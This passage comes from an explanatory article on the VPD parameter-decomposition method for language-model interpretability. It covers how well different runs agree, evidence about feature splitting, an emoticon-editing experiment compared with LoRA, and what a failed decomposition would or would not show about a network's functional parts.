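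Repeated runs of VPD also produce subcomponents that match poorly. When the researchers paired each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. For the directions that subcomponents write along, the average similarity was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for the corresponding directions of transcoders trained in the usual way.

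Two runs can have low similarity even when they found the same mechanisms. For example, a matrix that copies two values can be split along its two axes or along axes turned by 45°. Both splits describe the same operation, but each piece of one has a similarity of only 0.5 with each piece of the other. Grouping subcomponents into larger components should remove such differences, but the researchers' grouping, which they had not tuned carefully, raised the average similarity only to 0.32. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct one.

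The poor agreement also weakens another piece of evidence against splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one, compared with 57% of the features in a small transcoder. But a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, so the steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence against splitting.

Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that responds to the start of an emoticon and changed the direction it writes along, which made the model complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. They compared this edit with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to make the same change.

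With only ten training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the hand edit in the text around emoticons but more in text generally. With 947 examples, it caused less in both. The researchers say they picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. The experiment confirms that this subcomponent's function roughly matches its label, but it does not show that decomposition is the best way to edit a model. LoRA also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find its training examples.

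### What a failed decomposition would look like

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. The assumption provides a way to find a network's parts, by looking for those the network needs for some inputs but not others. They also say that a network that did use all its mechanisms equally on every input could not be divided into separable functional units. That claim is too strong, because the arms, linkage and valve of Watt's governor all work whenever the engine runs, and they are still different parts.

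If a network did not use its weights selectively, VPD could fail in two ways. It could mark nearly every subcomponent as important for nearly every input, as SPD did with the copying matrix. Or, if the penalty on importance was too strong, it could mark only a few and fail to reproduce the network's output. So VPD can assume selective use and still not find it. In the language model, VPD marks only 2.1% of subcomponents as important, with a moderate rise in loss, which is evidence that the model uses its weights selectively. But the adversary's success suggests that VPD also partly fails in the second way.

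A complete failure to decompose a network would not show that it has no functional parts. The optimiser might have missed a good decomposition, or the parts might always be active, like those of the governor. The network's mechanisms might also not add up to its weights, as Olah and colleagues suspect of compressed networks. Equally good decompositions that assigned different tasks to their components would be stronger evidence against functional parts. Different runs of VPD agree poorly, which raises this possibility, but similarity scores alone cannot show whether the tasks differ.

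If a network's components are sparsely used and have stable tasks but cannot safely be removed in every combination, it is best classed as an integrated system. It has functional parts, so the strong thesis is false of it. Whether it is also nearly decomposable depends on which interactions count. In this language model, removing random fractions of the unimportant subcomponents raises the loss by only 0.13, so ignoring their interactions usually causes a small error. But removing some combinations does enormous damage, so ignoring the interactions is unsafe for anyone who needs to know the model's worst-case behavior.
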